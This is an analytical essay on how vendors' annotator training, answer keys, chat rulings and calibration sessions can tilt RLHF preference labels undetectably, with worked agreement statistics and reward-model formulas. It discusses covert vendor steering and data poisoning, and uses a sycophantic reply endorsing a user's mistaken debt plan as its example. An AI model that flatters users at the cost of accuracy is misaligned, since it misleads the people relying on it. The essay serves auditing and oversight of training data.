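# How annotator training, guideline interpretation and calibration sessions can shift AI preference labels

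## How vendors train annotators and settle unclear cases

Companies that build chatbots train them partly on human judgments of their replies. An annotator, also called a rater, labeler or tutor, reads two or more replies to the same message and records which one is better. These records are called preference data, and the training method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The AI developer, or client, often buys the labels from a vendor, a company that recruits, trains and manages annotators. Hovde (2025), in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, a white paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, puts each leading AI lab's spending on annotation companies at roughly $1 billion a year, which covers all kinds of annotated data. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, relays a report by the news site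 404 Media that OpenAI has thousands of contractors helping to improve its models.

Annotators judge replies using written guidelines, but no guidelines cover every case. For some pairs of replies, an annotator who has read the guidelines carefully could defend either choice. Unless someone rules on these cases, each annotator decides alone. Vendors make many of these rulings.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in March 2023 that the bias that made him most nervous was that of the human feedback raters. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2026) reproduces the remark in the slides for a short course. Because vendors train raters, the question is whether a vendor could tilt a whole workforce's labels toward a political view, a value or flattery of the user when the client has not asked for it. The question is hardest when every annotator honestly picks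 the reply they believe the guidelines favor, and when inter-annotator agreement, the rate at which annotators give the same item the same label, is high. A shared tilt is a shift in one direction common to all or most annotators on a project.

### A pair that the guidelines leave open

Suppose a user with three debts tells a chatbot she will pay off the smallest one first because this saves the most interest, and asks for a monthly schedule. She is wrong, because her smallest debt has the lowest rate. One reply calls the plan excellent, agrees about the interest and provides the schedule. The other politely tells her that clearing a small debt early can feel good, but that starting with the highest rate will cost her less, and provides a schedule that does this. The project guidelines include both warmth and accuracy as criteria but don't specify which matters more when they conflict.

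Many people would quickly call the second reply better. But it is less warm and lacks the schedule she asked for, so an annotator could sincerely cite the guidelines in choosing the first. Ranking the criteria may not settle the choice. Under Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, a template from one of the larger vendors, annotators rank replies by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, in that order. The template defines a helpful reply as one that follows the instructions and helps solve the task, but two honest readers could disagree about whether a schedule built on a false belief does that.

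The gap is common. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert counts sycophancy among the biases that clients often would not think to cover in the labeling criteria they give vendors. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy.

### From the client's order to the trained model

After signing a contract, the client and vendor agree on the instructions, which Lambert describes as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. In his example of a smaller deal, worth about $500,000, the vendor delivers weekly batches over six weeks. The first weeks are partly for calibration, and the client expects to throw out more of the early batches than of the later ones.

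Either the AI developer or the vendor may write the guidelines. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) describes the company's own guidelines, which barred reviewers from favoring any political group, and weekly meetings in which its staff answered reviewers' questions and clarified the guidance. Partnership on AI's *Good Instructions Checklist for Data Enrichment Projects* (2022) places responsibility for working conditions with developers, whose choices shape them, and lists what clear task instructions should contain. *Team pod structure*, from the vendor micro1, assigns the drafting to the vendor. A few experienced annotators try out the draft on a first set of tasks, and a project manager and the client's research team review the results.

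The vendor also recruits the annotators. Mercor says it has a pool of more than 300,000 experts. It selects from them based on interviews, work history, education and publications, then shows the client their profiles. Recruits sign an agreement that protects the client's data and intellectual property, according to Mercor's glossary for them. The agreement presumably also limits what they can tell outsiders about their instructions.

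Recruits then go through onboarding, the training before any paid labeling. According to micro1's guide to running a data platform, its recruits study example tasks and instructional videos, then do several rounds of practice tasks with feedback after each. They must also pass the project's benchmark tasks, a qualifying test, before they start production work.

An annotator who has passed might then see the debt pair. He marks a preference and, under Mercor's template, also writes his reasons and any trade-off he made. A reviewer may check the label against the guidelines. The vendor occasionally adds a gold item, which has a known correct label, to check whether the annotator still follows the instructions. The vendor then sends the label to the client with the rest of the week's batch.

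The client can use the batch to train a reward model, a second model that takes a message and a reply and returns a score. For each pair of replies, the training algorithm adjusts the model to raise the score of the reply the annotator chose relative to the other. After many pairs, the reward model gives high scores to replies that resemble those annotators chose, and it can do so even for messages no annotator saw. The client then trains the chatbot to produce replies that score well.

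The resulting label records very little of the annotator's thinking. Lambert notes that some early projects collected preferences on an eight-point scale but reduced each one to a binary choice before training the reward model. He adds that the chosen reply is often just better than the other, and that both may be wrong. If an annotator chooses the agreeable reply in the debt pair, the choice alone doesn't show whether he cared about the warmth, the schedule or something a team lead had told him.

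### Where interpretation enters

The choice of worked examples is the first point at which labels can shift. Mercor advises clients to show good submissions in green and bad ones in red, to give a reason for each, and to include edge cases. Showing an edge case in green in effect settles how annotators should handle it. If a pair like the debtor's appears among the examples, every newcomer learns how to treat similar pairs before doing any paid work, even though the text of the guidelines has not changed.

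The answer key of the qualifying test has more force, because a recruit who disagrees with it may not get the job. At micro1, the first batch of tasks becomes the benchmark for later recruits, and the company expects their answers to be nearly the same as the first team's. Encord, which makes annotation software, advises its users to have experts create the reference labels and then train annotators to replicate them. This is good practice where a correct label exists. HumanSignal's *Scaling AI Data Quality* cites a 2016 experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which crowd workers received an interactive tutorial, feedback and a competency test. Precision (the share of reported findings that were right) rose alongside this training from 0.50 to 0.77, and recall (the share of true findings that workers caught) rose from 0.70 to 0.78. Both measures require right answers. In an unclear case, the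 key contains only its writer's interpretation, and a recruit with a different but permissible interpretation has to drop it or fail.

Reviewers pass on an interpretation of the guidelines to the annotators they check. micro1 tells its annotators that they will get feedback through direct messages, group chats, comments on tasks and general guidance in team channels, and that it tracks their quality scores and adherence to the guidelines. According to micro1's outline of its teams, its reviewers are senior annotators promoted for consistent performance, so people who fit the existing standard check everyone else's work. The company has sensible reasons for this arrangement, which would spread a sound interpretation as fast as an odd one.

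Reviewers grade with a rubric, a list of criteria, and small choices in it can affect their grades. Mercor's *Writing great instructions* includes a sample rubric for replies that annotators write themselves. It lists failing to correct a factual error in the user's message as a minor error, the same grade as British spelling. Mercor offers the sample as a starting point, and a reply must correct the error to get the top grade for accuracy. But a reviewer who applied the minor-error grade to the debt pair would still have a written reason to treat the missing correction lightly.

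Most unclear cases come up only after work has begun, when annotators ask questions. Of the vendors discussed here, Mercor gives the most detailed advice on handling them. It reports that projects most often keep a "Clarification tracker", a spreadsheet where annotators enter issues directly or through a form. Leads from the vendor and the client discuss and answer each entry, and frequent questions go into a tidier list in the instructions. Mercor also recommends numbering every version of the instructions and recording which version was in force when each label was made, so that no annotators are penalized for breaking a rule that did not yet exist.

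Under this process, the client takes part in each ruling and has a record of it afterward. In the same document, Mercor warns that it is "usually very tempting" to keep clarifications in a Slack channel instead, which makes it hard for new people to catch up. It would also make it hard for a client to learn why labels changed in, say, the third week.

Annotators interpret guidelines most intensively in calibration sessions, where they compare their labels on the same items and hear, or agree, how to judge such items in future. *Calibration Sessions*, a page of Kore.ai's software documentation, describes the process for teams that do the similar work of scoring customer-service calls. Participants first score the same conversations independently, without seeing their colleagues' scores. A manager then compares the scores in a debrief, resolves the differences and sets reference scores. Scoring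 independently keeps the group from influencing each person's first judgment, but the manager decides what counts as correct. Masakhane, a research community for African languages, advises annotation projects to repeat calibration until they reach acceptable agreement. This rule tests for consistency, so a group could satisfy it by agreeing on either reply to the debtor.

The table shows who usually decides what. Vendors describe these channels in some detail but rarely list what the client receives from each, so the last column is partly inferred.

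| Point of interpretation | Who usually decides | What the client normally sees |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | The client, or the vendor with the client's review | The full text |
| Worked examples | Whoever maintains the instructions, often the vendor | Examples in the document, though perhaps not those in practice rounds |
| Answer key of the qualifying test | The vendor's first team, after a joint review of the pilot | The pilot tasks |
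| Reviewers' feedback | The vendor's reviewers and team leads | The finished labels |
| Answers in chat channels | The vendor's team leads | Little, unless its own staff read the channel |
| Log of clarifications | Leads from both companies | Each entry, if both sides keep the log |
| Calibration sessions | The vendor's training lead, or the client in meetings it runs | Agreement figures and any written ruling |

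How much a client can see also depends on the contract. At micro1, the client reviews finished tasks only "in some pipelines". The company's platform records every stage of a task in an audit trail, which is a safeguard, but the trail would not include a private message that changed how an annotator thinks. Mercor argues that vendors who charge per task have an incentive to hide how they manage annotators and what they tell annotators to do. Mercor sells the hourly alternative, so this is a competitor's account, though the incentive is plausible. Mercor also says that instructions are almost certain to change within a month, so a client who read them carefully at the start knows only part of what annotators later work from. Buyers cannot fill the gap with summary figures, because aggregate accuracy numbers obscure variation from task to task, according to Label Studio, an annotation tool.

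### Specification, drift and steering

A shift in labels can be legitimate, and often the client wants it. The developer of an AI financial adviser may tell its vendor that accuracy always matters more than warmth, and all the annotators will then choose the response that politely corrects the user. This is specification, which the client pays for, even when it is contentious. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, from December 2024, relays a TechCrunch report that Google, as the client, had changed a rule for contractors at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm. Contractors who had been allowed to skip questions far outside their expertise were now told to rate the parts they understood and add a note. One contractor objected that skipping had helped accuracy. Google replied that ratings do not directly affect its algorithms but, in aggregate, help it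 measure how its systems perform.

Drift can happen without anyone intending it. A busy team lead might answer a question about the debt pair in good faith, saying that the kinder reply is fine. A reviewer repeats this to ten people, and by the next batch it is standard practice on the project. HumanSignal observes that where a rubric has no policy for edge cases, annotators fill the gap with personal judgment, and personal judgments at least tend to differ. A casual ruling replaces them with a single judgment. Hindustan Times' *Human gold standards are built, not given*, an opinion column on human review of AI, makes the general point that five people who follow the same incomplete rule will agree remarkably well and still be wrong.

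Steering is deliberate: someone at the vendor chooses examples, answer keys or rulings to produce an outcome they prefer, and does not tell the client. Hovde warns of something close to this when she writes that a foreign competitor in control of an annotation company could poison training data, but she cites no instance. Her scenario involves incorrect or faulty data, which a check might catch, but a vendor that steered only on unclear cases would deliver labels that the guidelines permit.

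The three cases differ in whether the client authorized the shift and whether the client knows about it. With specification, the client authorized the shift and knows about it. With drift, the client did not authorize the shift, and nobody has noticed it. With steering, the client did not authorize the shift, and the vendor knows about it but does not tell the client. The labels could be identical in all three cases, so telling them apart requires records of who decided what and who was told.

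It is not always clear whether a vendor's ruling clarifies the client's guidelines or changes them, or whether the client has really authorized it. When OpenAI revised the Model Spec, its public document on model behavior, in August 2025, it separated changes of principle from clarifications, which fitted the existing principles but were needed because the wording had left room for interpretation. A vendor's ruling will nearly always look like a clarification to the people who make it, but "choose the kinder reply" could be either, depending on what the client meant by warmth. A client's lead who approves forty tracker entries in one afternoon has authorized them in some sense, but may not have considered each one carefully. If a vendor discovers that its labels have drifted toward agreeable replies for months and delivers the next batch without telling the client, the drift is no longer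 just accidental.

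## Why high agreement cannot reveal a shared tilt

Clients rely on inter-annotator agreement because two people who have never spoken but choose the same reply nine times in ten are presumably responding to something in the replies. In *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022), which applies methods from psychological testing to language models, the agreement that counts is between raters who work independently from shared instructions. But annotators who share instructions can also share an interpretation of them, which raises agreement whether or not the client intended that interpretation.

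### Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement makes annotators look better than they are, because two people who toss coins to choose between two replies will still match half the time. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, takes out the matches that chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which two annotators match, and p_e is the share on which they would match if each labeled at random at their usual rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The correction can be large. For *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark of devices in news articles that trigger cognitive biases, two annotators looked for appeals to the bandwagon effect and agreed on 45 of 50 articles (90%). One had marked the effect in three articles and the other in four, so random marking at those rates would have produced 87% agreement, and their kappa was 0.23.

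Kappa can reveal a tilt that only some annotators have. In the same project, one annotator marked negativity bias in 24 articles and the other in 11, which *BAIT* attributes to a difference in threshold. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced annotators reached 62% exact agreement on whether a text expressed stigma. In the next round, a newcomer worked with two experienced annotators, and agreement fell to 39%. The newcomer found stigma in 67% of the items, while the other two found it in 30% and 25%.

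Those figures don't show who was right. The newcomer may have been careless, or may have noticed stigma that the others had learned to overlook. A manager could restore agreement by retraining either side to match the other. Kappa depends on how much the annotators differ from one another, so a shift they all share can leave it unchanged or even raise it.

### What the labels can identify

A simple model makes this limit exact. Suppose that one reply in each pair is warmer than the other. If an annotator has a 90% chance of choosing the warmer reply, the odds are 9 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds: ln 9, or about 2.2, for a 90% chance, and 0 for an even one. The model adds up three influences on the annotator:

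log-odds of choosing the warmer reply = q + t + e

The first term, q, is item quality, or how much better the warmer reply is by the client's own standard. It is negative if the warmer reply is worse. The second, t, is the shared tilt, which has the same value for everyone in the model. The last, e, is individual noise, such as one annotator's taste, tiredness or misreading, and it averages to zero across the workforce.

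Suppose the labels show that a typical annotator has a 90% chance of choosing the warmer reply to some message, so that q + t is 2.2. The warmer reply may be much better, with no tilt (q = 2.2, t = 0), or it may be somewhat worse, with a strong tilt that outweighs the difference (q = −1, t = 3.2). Both explanations predict the same labels. This is also true across a whole dataset, because adding any constant to t and subtracting it from every q leaves the predictions unchanged. One workforce's labels therefore identify the sum of quality and tilt, but not either one separately.

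With a hundred times as many annotators, the client could estimate q + t about ten times as precisely, because the noise shrinks with the square root of the number of people, but still could not separate q from t. Majority voting has the same limitation, since it cancels mistakes that differ from person to person but preserves any tilt the voters share.

Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, reaches a similar conclusion from the philosophy of interpretation. Where stated principles do not determine a label, a further judgment must decide it, perhaps through annotator instructions or a tie-breaking rule. The dataset may look faithful to the principles, but nobody can recover that judgment from the labels alone.

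Several kinds of audit can separate the two terms by using information from outside the labels. The most familiar kind uses gold items, whose known answers fix q for those pairs. Gold items would catch a tilt that affected every pair. Suppose annotators who get 95% of gold items right, which is odds of 19 to 1, all acquire a tilt of 2.2 toward warmth, which multiplies their odds of choosing the warmer reply by about 9. Their odds of being right would fall to 19 to 9, or 68%, on items where the warmer reply is wrong, and their accuracy would rise to 99% on items where it is right. If the gold set contained equal numbers of both, the average score would drop from 95% to about 84%, which a supervisor would surely notice.

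This check misses a ruling that applies only to pairs the guidelines leave open. The tilt is then 2.2 on open pairs and zero on clear ones. An open pair has no known correct label, so it is not a valid gold item. If the vendor includes one anyway and takes the answer from its own ruling, annotators will get higher gold scores for following the tilt.

Careful projects often rely on checks that cannot detect a shared tilt. In *Play Favorites* (2025), which measures whether AI judges favor their own output, three members of an in-house team scored each reply. Raters who repeatedly failed attention checks were removed. On a gold set of 210 items, the team matched a second, more expert team 91% of the time on average, and all three raters agreed on 81% of the full dataset. Nothing suggests that these raters had a tilt, but both teams had trained on the project's guidelines, and an interpretation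 they shared would not have lowered either figure.

### A worked example with 10,000 pairs

Suppose a vendor's annotators label 10,000 pairs. In 8,000 of them the right reply is clear, and each annotator independently picks it 95% of the time. The other 2,000 are open, like the pair about the user with three debts, and annotators split evenly on them.

Two annotators match on a clear pair if both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time. On an open pair they match 50% of the time. Overall agreement is therefore 0.8 × 90.5% + 0.2 × 50% = 82.4%. If the software shows the replies in random order, annotators choose the first reply about as often as the second, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.824 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 0.65.

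Suppose a team lead tells annotators to choose the kinder reply in pairs where the guidelines permit either. The annotators think this is a sensible reading of the guidelines and follow it 90% of the time. Any two annotators now agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of these pairs, and the vendor's quality report improves.

| Measure | Before the ruling | After the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Score on gold items, all clear | 95% | 95% |
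| Agreement on clear pairs | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Agreement on open pairs | 50% | 82% |
| Overall agreement | 82.4% | 88.8% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Open pairs on which one annotator picks the kinder reply | 50% | 90% |
| Open pairs on which a majority of three picks it | 50% | 97.2% |

Annotators have not become better at judging clear pairs. With one label per pair, about 800 labels, or 8% of the batch, have shifted to the kinder response. The figures the client usually sees have improved or stayed the same.

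If the client pays for three labels per pair and keeps the majority choice, accuracy on clear pairs rises from 95% to 99.3%, which is why clients pay for it. The same procedure raises the share of open pairs that go to the kinder reply from 90% to 97.2%, or to 99.1% with five annotators. Majority voting removes most of the 10% of choices that depart from the ruling, as if they were noise, although some may come from annotators who still read the guidelines as the client meant them.

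If the team lead had instead told annotators to choose the reply that corrects the user, and they had followed this ruling equally often, the quality report would still have shown 88.8% agreement and a kappa of 0.78. A client therefore could not tell from these figures whether the vendor had made its data more honest or more flattering.

A client that sees agreement jump while gold scores stay flat can infer that annotators have converged on something the gold items do not cover, and it could reasonably ask the vendor what changed. Agreement would also reach 88.8% if annotators learned to judge clear pairs correctly 99.2% of the time and still split evenly on open ones, but their gold scores would then rise from 95% to about 99%. But a good clarification would produce this pattern just as a bad one would, and the client can see it only with figures from before the ruling. If the vendor taught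 the ruling during onboarding, agreement was 88.8% from the first week.

A better coefficient would not reveal a shared tilt. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, criticize kappa because it uses each observer's own labeling habits as the baseline, so some systematic disagreements can inflate the score. They recommend Krippendorff's alpha, which handles any number of observers, missing labels and several kinds of scale. But alpha is also calculated only from the labels. With balanced choices between two replies and this many pairs, it gives practically the same values as kappa, 0.65 before the ruling and 0.78 after.

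### Reliability and validity

Measurement theory distinguishes reliability from validity, which are easy to confuse in a quality report. Labels are reliable if the same process would produce them again, and valid if they measure what they are supposed to measure, which here is the client's standard for a good reply. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high is reliable but not valid.

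Klaus Krippendorff, after whom alpha is named, worked on content analysis, the systematic coding of texts by human readers. His *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide for users of a text-analysis program, distinguishes three kinds of reliability. Stability means that one coder gives the same answers when coding the same documents again. Replicability means that different coders, working independently from the same instructions, produce the same data. Accuracy means that the data match a trusted standard, and systematic biases reduce it. Krippendorff considers accuracy the strongest evidence, but he settles for replicability because trusted standards are rarely available, and where one exists there is little reason to pay coders except to test small samples.

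Preference labeling is in the same position. A client who had a trusted answer for every pair would not need annotators. Gold items provide trusted answers for only a small sample of clear cases, so the client has to rely on agreement for the rest.

Krippendorff accepts agreement as evidence of replicability only under strict conditions. Coders must not discuss the task with each other, they must work from identical written instructions "and only these", and another team must be able to repeat any training they receive. He warns that thorough but undocumented training, discussion of how to interpret the instructions, and settling doubts by consensus all produce deceptively high agreement. This warning applies to calibration sessions and to rulings in a chat channel, which are training that nobody outside the channel can repeat.

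Suppose the client in the worked example gives its written guidelines, without the team lead's ruling, to a new group of equally skilled annotators. They split evenly on the open pairs, so a new annotator and one of the vendor's annotators agree on only half of these. Overall agreement between the two groups is 82.4%, compared with 88.8% among the vendor's own annotators, so the labels were less replicable than they looked. If the vendor had written the ruling into the guidelines, the new group would have followed it too, and agreement between the groups would have been 88.8%. Krippendorff's conditions test whether the written instructions contain everything that shaped the labels, not whether those instructions are right, but a client can at least read a written ruling and object to it.

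People often treat agreement as the first step toward validity because they assume that labels which vary between annotators cannot be measuring much. Pamela Moss, a scholar of educational assessment, questioned this in a 1994 article that asked whether there can be validity without reliability. Mislevy (1994) replied in *Can There Be Reliability Without "Reliability"?* that there can be if reliability means only particular indices, such as the correlation between raters, but not if it means that the evidence is credible for the conclusion someone wants to draw.

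Before the ruling, annotators split evenly on the open pairs. The agreement index was low, but the split was arguably more credible evidence than the later labels. From it, the client could correctly infer that its guidelines did not settle these cases and that competent readers differed. After the ruling, the index was higher, but the labels no longer showed this disagreement. The client would now see 90% support for the kinder reply and might reasonably conclude that people prefer it. If the client had approved the ruling, it would know that the 90% measured how well annotators followed an instruction.

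### From the labels to the chatbot

The next step is to work out how strongly a 90% preference on open pairs could affect a trained model. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, set out the standard formulas. Reward models usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each reply a score r and assumes that the difference between two scores determines how often people prefer one to the other:

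P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equivalently, the gap between the scores equals the log-odds of the preference. An even split produces a gap of 0, and a 90% preference produces ln 9, or about 2.2. The clear pairs, which annotators label correctly 95% of the time, produce ln 19, or about 2.9. The reward model would thus learn to favor kindness on open pairs about three-quarters as strongly as it favors the right answer on clear ones. If the client trains on the majority choice of three annotators, the kinder response wins 97.2% of the time and the gap grows to about 3.5.

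When the client trains the chatbot on these scores, a penalty keeps it from moving too far from the starting model. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and a number β sets its weight:

maximize: average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

A smaller β allows the chatbot to move further. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one reply to another can no longer improve the total, which implies that for any two replies to the same message

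new odds of A over B = old odds × exp((r_A − r_B) / β)

With a gap of ln 9, training multiplies the odds of the kinder reply by 9 if β = 1 and by 81 if β = 0.5. Suppose the starting model would choose the kinder of the two replies to the woman with the debts 10% of the time. After training, it would choose that reply 50% of the time at β = 1 and 90% of the time at β = 0.5. A tilt that reached 90% in the labels can therefore become stronger or weaker in the chatbot, depending on the starting model and on β, which the client chooses for other reasons.

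These figures assume that the reward model reproduces the annotators' 90% preference exactly and can distinguish open pairs from clear ones. If it cannot distinguish them and learns a single general preference for kindness, the clear pairs will weaken the effect on open pairs, but some of the effect will extend to the clear pairs. The formula also describes the result of perfect optimization. In practice, developers train for a limited time on a sample of messages, with a model that cannot adjust its odds separately for every pair of replies.

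There is evidence that real training can fall well short of this end point. Buyl and colleagues trained reward models on two public preference datasets, then used those models to train two small chatbots based on Llama-3 8B and Mistral-7B. They ranked 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "avoid harm", by how often people and models favoured each one when it conflicted with another. The reward models mostly matched the human annotators, ordering between 14% and 21% of pairs of principles differently. The trained chatbots ordered between 44% and 71% differently, and were no closer to the annotators than before training.

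That is some comfort, but probably not much, because the researchers trained small models in compressed form and measured a chatbot's priorities by asking it which of two replies was better. A model's answer to that question may differ from the replies it writes for users. Developers would also be unlikely to keep paying for preference data that had no effect on their products. The multipliers of 9 and 81 are best read as the result of fully successful training under the assumptions above.

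### Whether open cases are too rare to matter

The example assumes that 20% of pairs are open. A client could object that its guidelines run to dozens of pages and nearly every pair has a defensible answer, so a vendor has very little room to steer. This is partly an empirical question, and Buyl and colleagues measured how often written principles fail to settle a choice.

The researchers used two datasets, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF. Neither came with a full list of the principles behind it, so they borrowed the 21 principles from an earlier project on writing rules for AI systems. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o which of the two replies in each pair better followed each principle, and allowed it to answer that neither did. They then sorted the pairs into three groups. In a consensus, at least one principle favors a reply and none favors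 the other. In a conflict, some principles favor one reply and some favor the other. For example, "Take an aspirin" may be more helpful than "See a doctor", which does better on referring people to experts. In a case of indifference, no principle favors either reply.

| Dataset | Consensus | Conflict | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (harmlessness part) | 50.7% | 16.3% | 33.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 39.1% | 13.5% | 47.4% |

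The principles left the choice open in 49% of pairs in the first dataset and 61% in the second. Both figures are well above the assumed 20%, but they probably overstate how much discretion a vendor has. The 21 principles are one sentence each, and a commercial project's guidelines would settle many of the pairs they leave undecided. Some pairs counted as indifference may also contain replies so alike that a ruling could not separate them. GPT-4o had to interpret each principle itself, and both datasets concentrate on safety, where principles conflict more often than in, say, requests to fix a spreadsheet. The conflict rates of 13.5% and 16.3% are the better guide to pairs like the debtor's, where warmth and accuracy favor different replies. These rates are somewhat below 20% but of the same order.

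Even when the principles agreed on a reply, the human label went against them in 28.9% of cases in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. The researchers call this arbitrary discretion, though some of it must reflect errors by GPT-4o or considerations missing from the list of principles. Anthropic had also largely left its crowd workers to judge for themselves what was helpful or harmful. If annotators depart from clear guidance that often, the worked example's 5% error rate is too low. An accuracy of 71% on clear pairs produces a reward gap of only 0.9, while a ruling that annotators follow 90% of the time produces a gap of 2.2. The reward model would therefore learn the ruling more firmly than the guidelines.

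The objection has another weakness, whatever the exact share of open pairs. If only 5% of pairs are open, the ruling changes about 200 labels in the batch of 10,000 and raises overall agreement from 88.5% to 90.1%, a change that few clients would investigate. On the open pairs, annotators still choose the kinder reply 90% of the time, and the reward gap is still 2.2 if the reward model can recognize such pairs. Rarity limits how many conversations a tilt can affect, but it also makes the tilt harder to notice. Rarity offers little protection when the open pairs concern one subject, such as a disputed political question, because a few labels may be most of what the reward model learns about that subject.

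A client could use the method of Buyl and colleagues to see how annotators decide its own open cases, but it would face the identification problem again. In the harmlessness data, "reject conspiracy theories" and "avoid racism and sexism" were among the principles that most often won a conflict, and "be helpful" and "protect free speech" were among those that most often lost. The researchers note that the low rank of helpfulness fits a dataset about avoiding harm. The ranking could also come from a view of free speech that the crowd workers shared, and the labels would look the same either way.

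## What rater training and group discussion do to judgments

The worked example assumed that a team lead could tell annotators to choose the kinder reply in open cases, and that they would do so 90% of the time while believing they were applying the guidelines. Much of the evidence on whether people behave like this predates chatbots. Survey researchers, examination boards and employers have been training people to make judgments for decades, and social psychologists have run experiments on how groups reach a shared judgment.

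### Rules that coders learn from their trainer

When a survey asks an open question, such as why someone left a job, coders sort the answers into categories. Researchers give the coders a coding scheme and train them to use it. If the coders then agree with each other, researchers usually assume that they learned the scheme from the training.

In *Codeertraining*, Bernts and Hak (1993) studied the training itself, which nobody had done empirically before. They presented five passages from transcripts of a researcher's conversations with two coders. The passages suggest that the coders also learned practical rules that the instructions neither contained nor justified, and that these rules produced part of the coders' agreement.

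Suppose one coder files the answer "I couldn't take any more" under working conditions and another files it under health. To keep things simple, the researcher tells them to put such answers under working conditions. The coders then agree on every similar answer, although nothing in the coding scheme supports that choice and another team might have chosen health.

Bernts and Hak conclude that the apparent success of coder training may be an artifact of the training itself, and they urge researchers to use stricter controls. Their setting closely resembles a calibration session, with a trainer in authority, written instructions that don't cover every case, and workers who want to apply them properly. A vendor has more power over workers than a survey researcher does, because its leads also grade the work and can decide who stays on the project. The evidence is limited to five passages involving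 two coders, which can show that the process occurs but not how much of the agreement came from unwritten rules, or whether those rules shifted the results in a particular direction.

### The dispute over essay scoring

Examination boards have faced the same problem on a much larger scale, because two teachers often give the same essay different marks. Haswell and Elliot (2019), in *Holistic Scoring of Written Discourse To 1985*, describe how British researchers began by pooling marks. Around 1934 Philip Hartog and Edmond Rhodes asked ten experienced teachers to mark 75 essays by general impression, on a hundred-point scale without a marking scheme. The pooled marks were more reliable than a single teacher's. In 1940 the chief examiner for Devon, England, used the method for some 2,500 children taking the entrance exam for secondary school. Four teachers marked each essay independently, and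 the final mark was the average of their marks.

American testing programs later preferred to make readers score more alike. They trained readers in depth with scoring guides and anchor essays, which are samples that illustrate the scores. If two readers still differed too much, the program adjusted the score, sometimes after a senior reader looked at the essay. An annotation project with worked examples, a qualifying test and reviewers follows much the same plan.

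Averaging teachers' judgments does not remove a bias they already share. Norming, the usual name for training readers to a common standard, can change that bias because it changes how the readers judge.

Davida Charney questioned norming in an influential 1984 article. According to *Assessment criteria in a large-scale writing test*, the factors she listed as helping readers agree included peer pressure, monitoring and the speed of rating, which have nothing to do with how good an essay is. Charney and, later, Brian Huot argued that norming produces agreement by narrowing what readers attend to. A reader who must keep pace with a group and match its scores does best to look for features that everyone can spot quickly, and may stop noticing an unusual argument. An annotator who works under time pressure, with a reviewer checking his labels, has similar reasons to look for whatever the reviewer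 looks for.

The testing profession's main reply is that a student's mark should not depend on who reads the essay. Wolfe, in *Uncovering Rater's Cognitive Processing and Focus Using Think-Aloud Protocols*, notes that test developers have become more attentive to rater effects, the distortions that raters introduce, because these can harm validity as well as reliability. Others defend shared norms as a form of expertise. *Teachers as Raters* uses the literary theorist Stanley Fish's term "interpretive community" for raters who share beliefs about how to judge writing, and links such communities to the absence of rater effects. Edward White, a leading proponent of this kind of scoring, also argued on practical grounds in 1984 that it had made it feasible to test writing directly. Some earlier English tests had contained no writing.

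There is evidence that training can pass on expert norms. In one experiment, 14 trainees who had passed an accuracy threshold gave scores with much the same average, spread and reliability as those of 16 experienced raters. However, the comparison excluded any trainees whose scores were not close enough to the expected ones to pass.

Agreement figures cannot settle this dispute. Stephen Wiseman, who became chief examiner in Devon in 1947, argued that properly testing validity would mean following the children into secondary school to see how well they did. The equivalent for the woman with three debts would be to find out a year later which reply had left her better off.

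Essay readers work under conditions much like those of annotators, with a scoring key, a supervisor and a job to keep, so the dispute applies well to annotation. But Charney's article raised questions and hypotheses about norming, and it is hard to estimate from them how large the effect would be on a given project. Annotation vendors also train people to apply another company's standard, which they may get wrong, whereas a testing program that trains readers for its own exam sets the standard itself.

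### Training toward a standard

Industrial psychologists have studied how to train managers to rate their staff fairly. An early approach, rater error training, warned managers about common mistakes such as leniency (rating everyone too high) and halo (letting one good quality raise all the other scores). The training reduced these errors but had almost no effect on accuracy. Bernardin and Pence reported in 1980 that it could even lower accuracy, because trainees picked up new rating habits.

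In 1981 Bernardin and Buckley proposed frame-of-reference training instead. The trainer gives raters a shared standard of good work for each dimension of performance. Raters typically then practice on sample performances and get feedback on their scores. *Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994), a meta-analysis, compared the effects of four kinds of training, including these two, on halo, leniency, rating accuracy and the accuracy of observation. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated the analysis with more than four times as many studies and found that frame-of-reference training improved accuracy. *Understanding Frame-of-Reference Training* (Woehr, 1994) found the same in a separate experiment with 174 subjects.

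These results mean that practice tasks, worked examples and feedback can make annotators more accurate as well as more likely to agree. But researchers need reference scores to measure accuracy, and these usually come from experts. Training that moves raters toward the experts' scores improves accuracy if the experts are right. If a vendor's answer key were biased, the same methods would presumably move annotators toward that bias, though this is an inference, since the trainers in this research were trying to teach a good standard.

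Training may also change what raters believe. In a thesis on the rating of college teachers, *An examination of the effects of rater training and individual prototypes*, Cotten (2004) studied raters' prototypes, or mental pictures of a good performer. Trained raters changed their prototypes more than raters in the control conditions did. An annotator whose idea of a good reply has changed in this way can follow a ruling without suppressing their own opinion, because their honest judgment already reflects the ruling.

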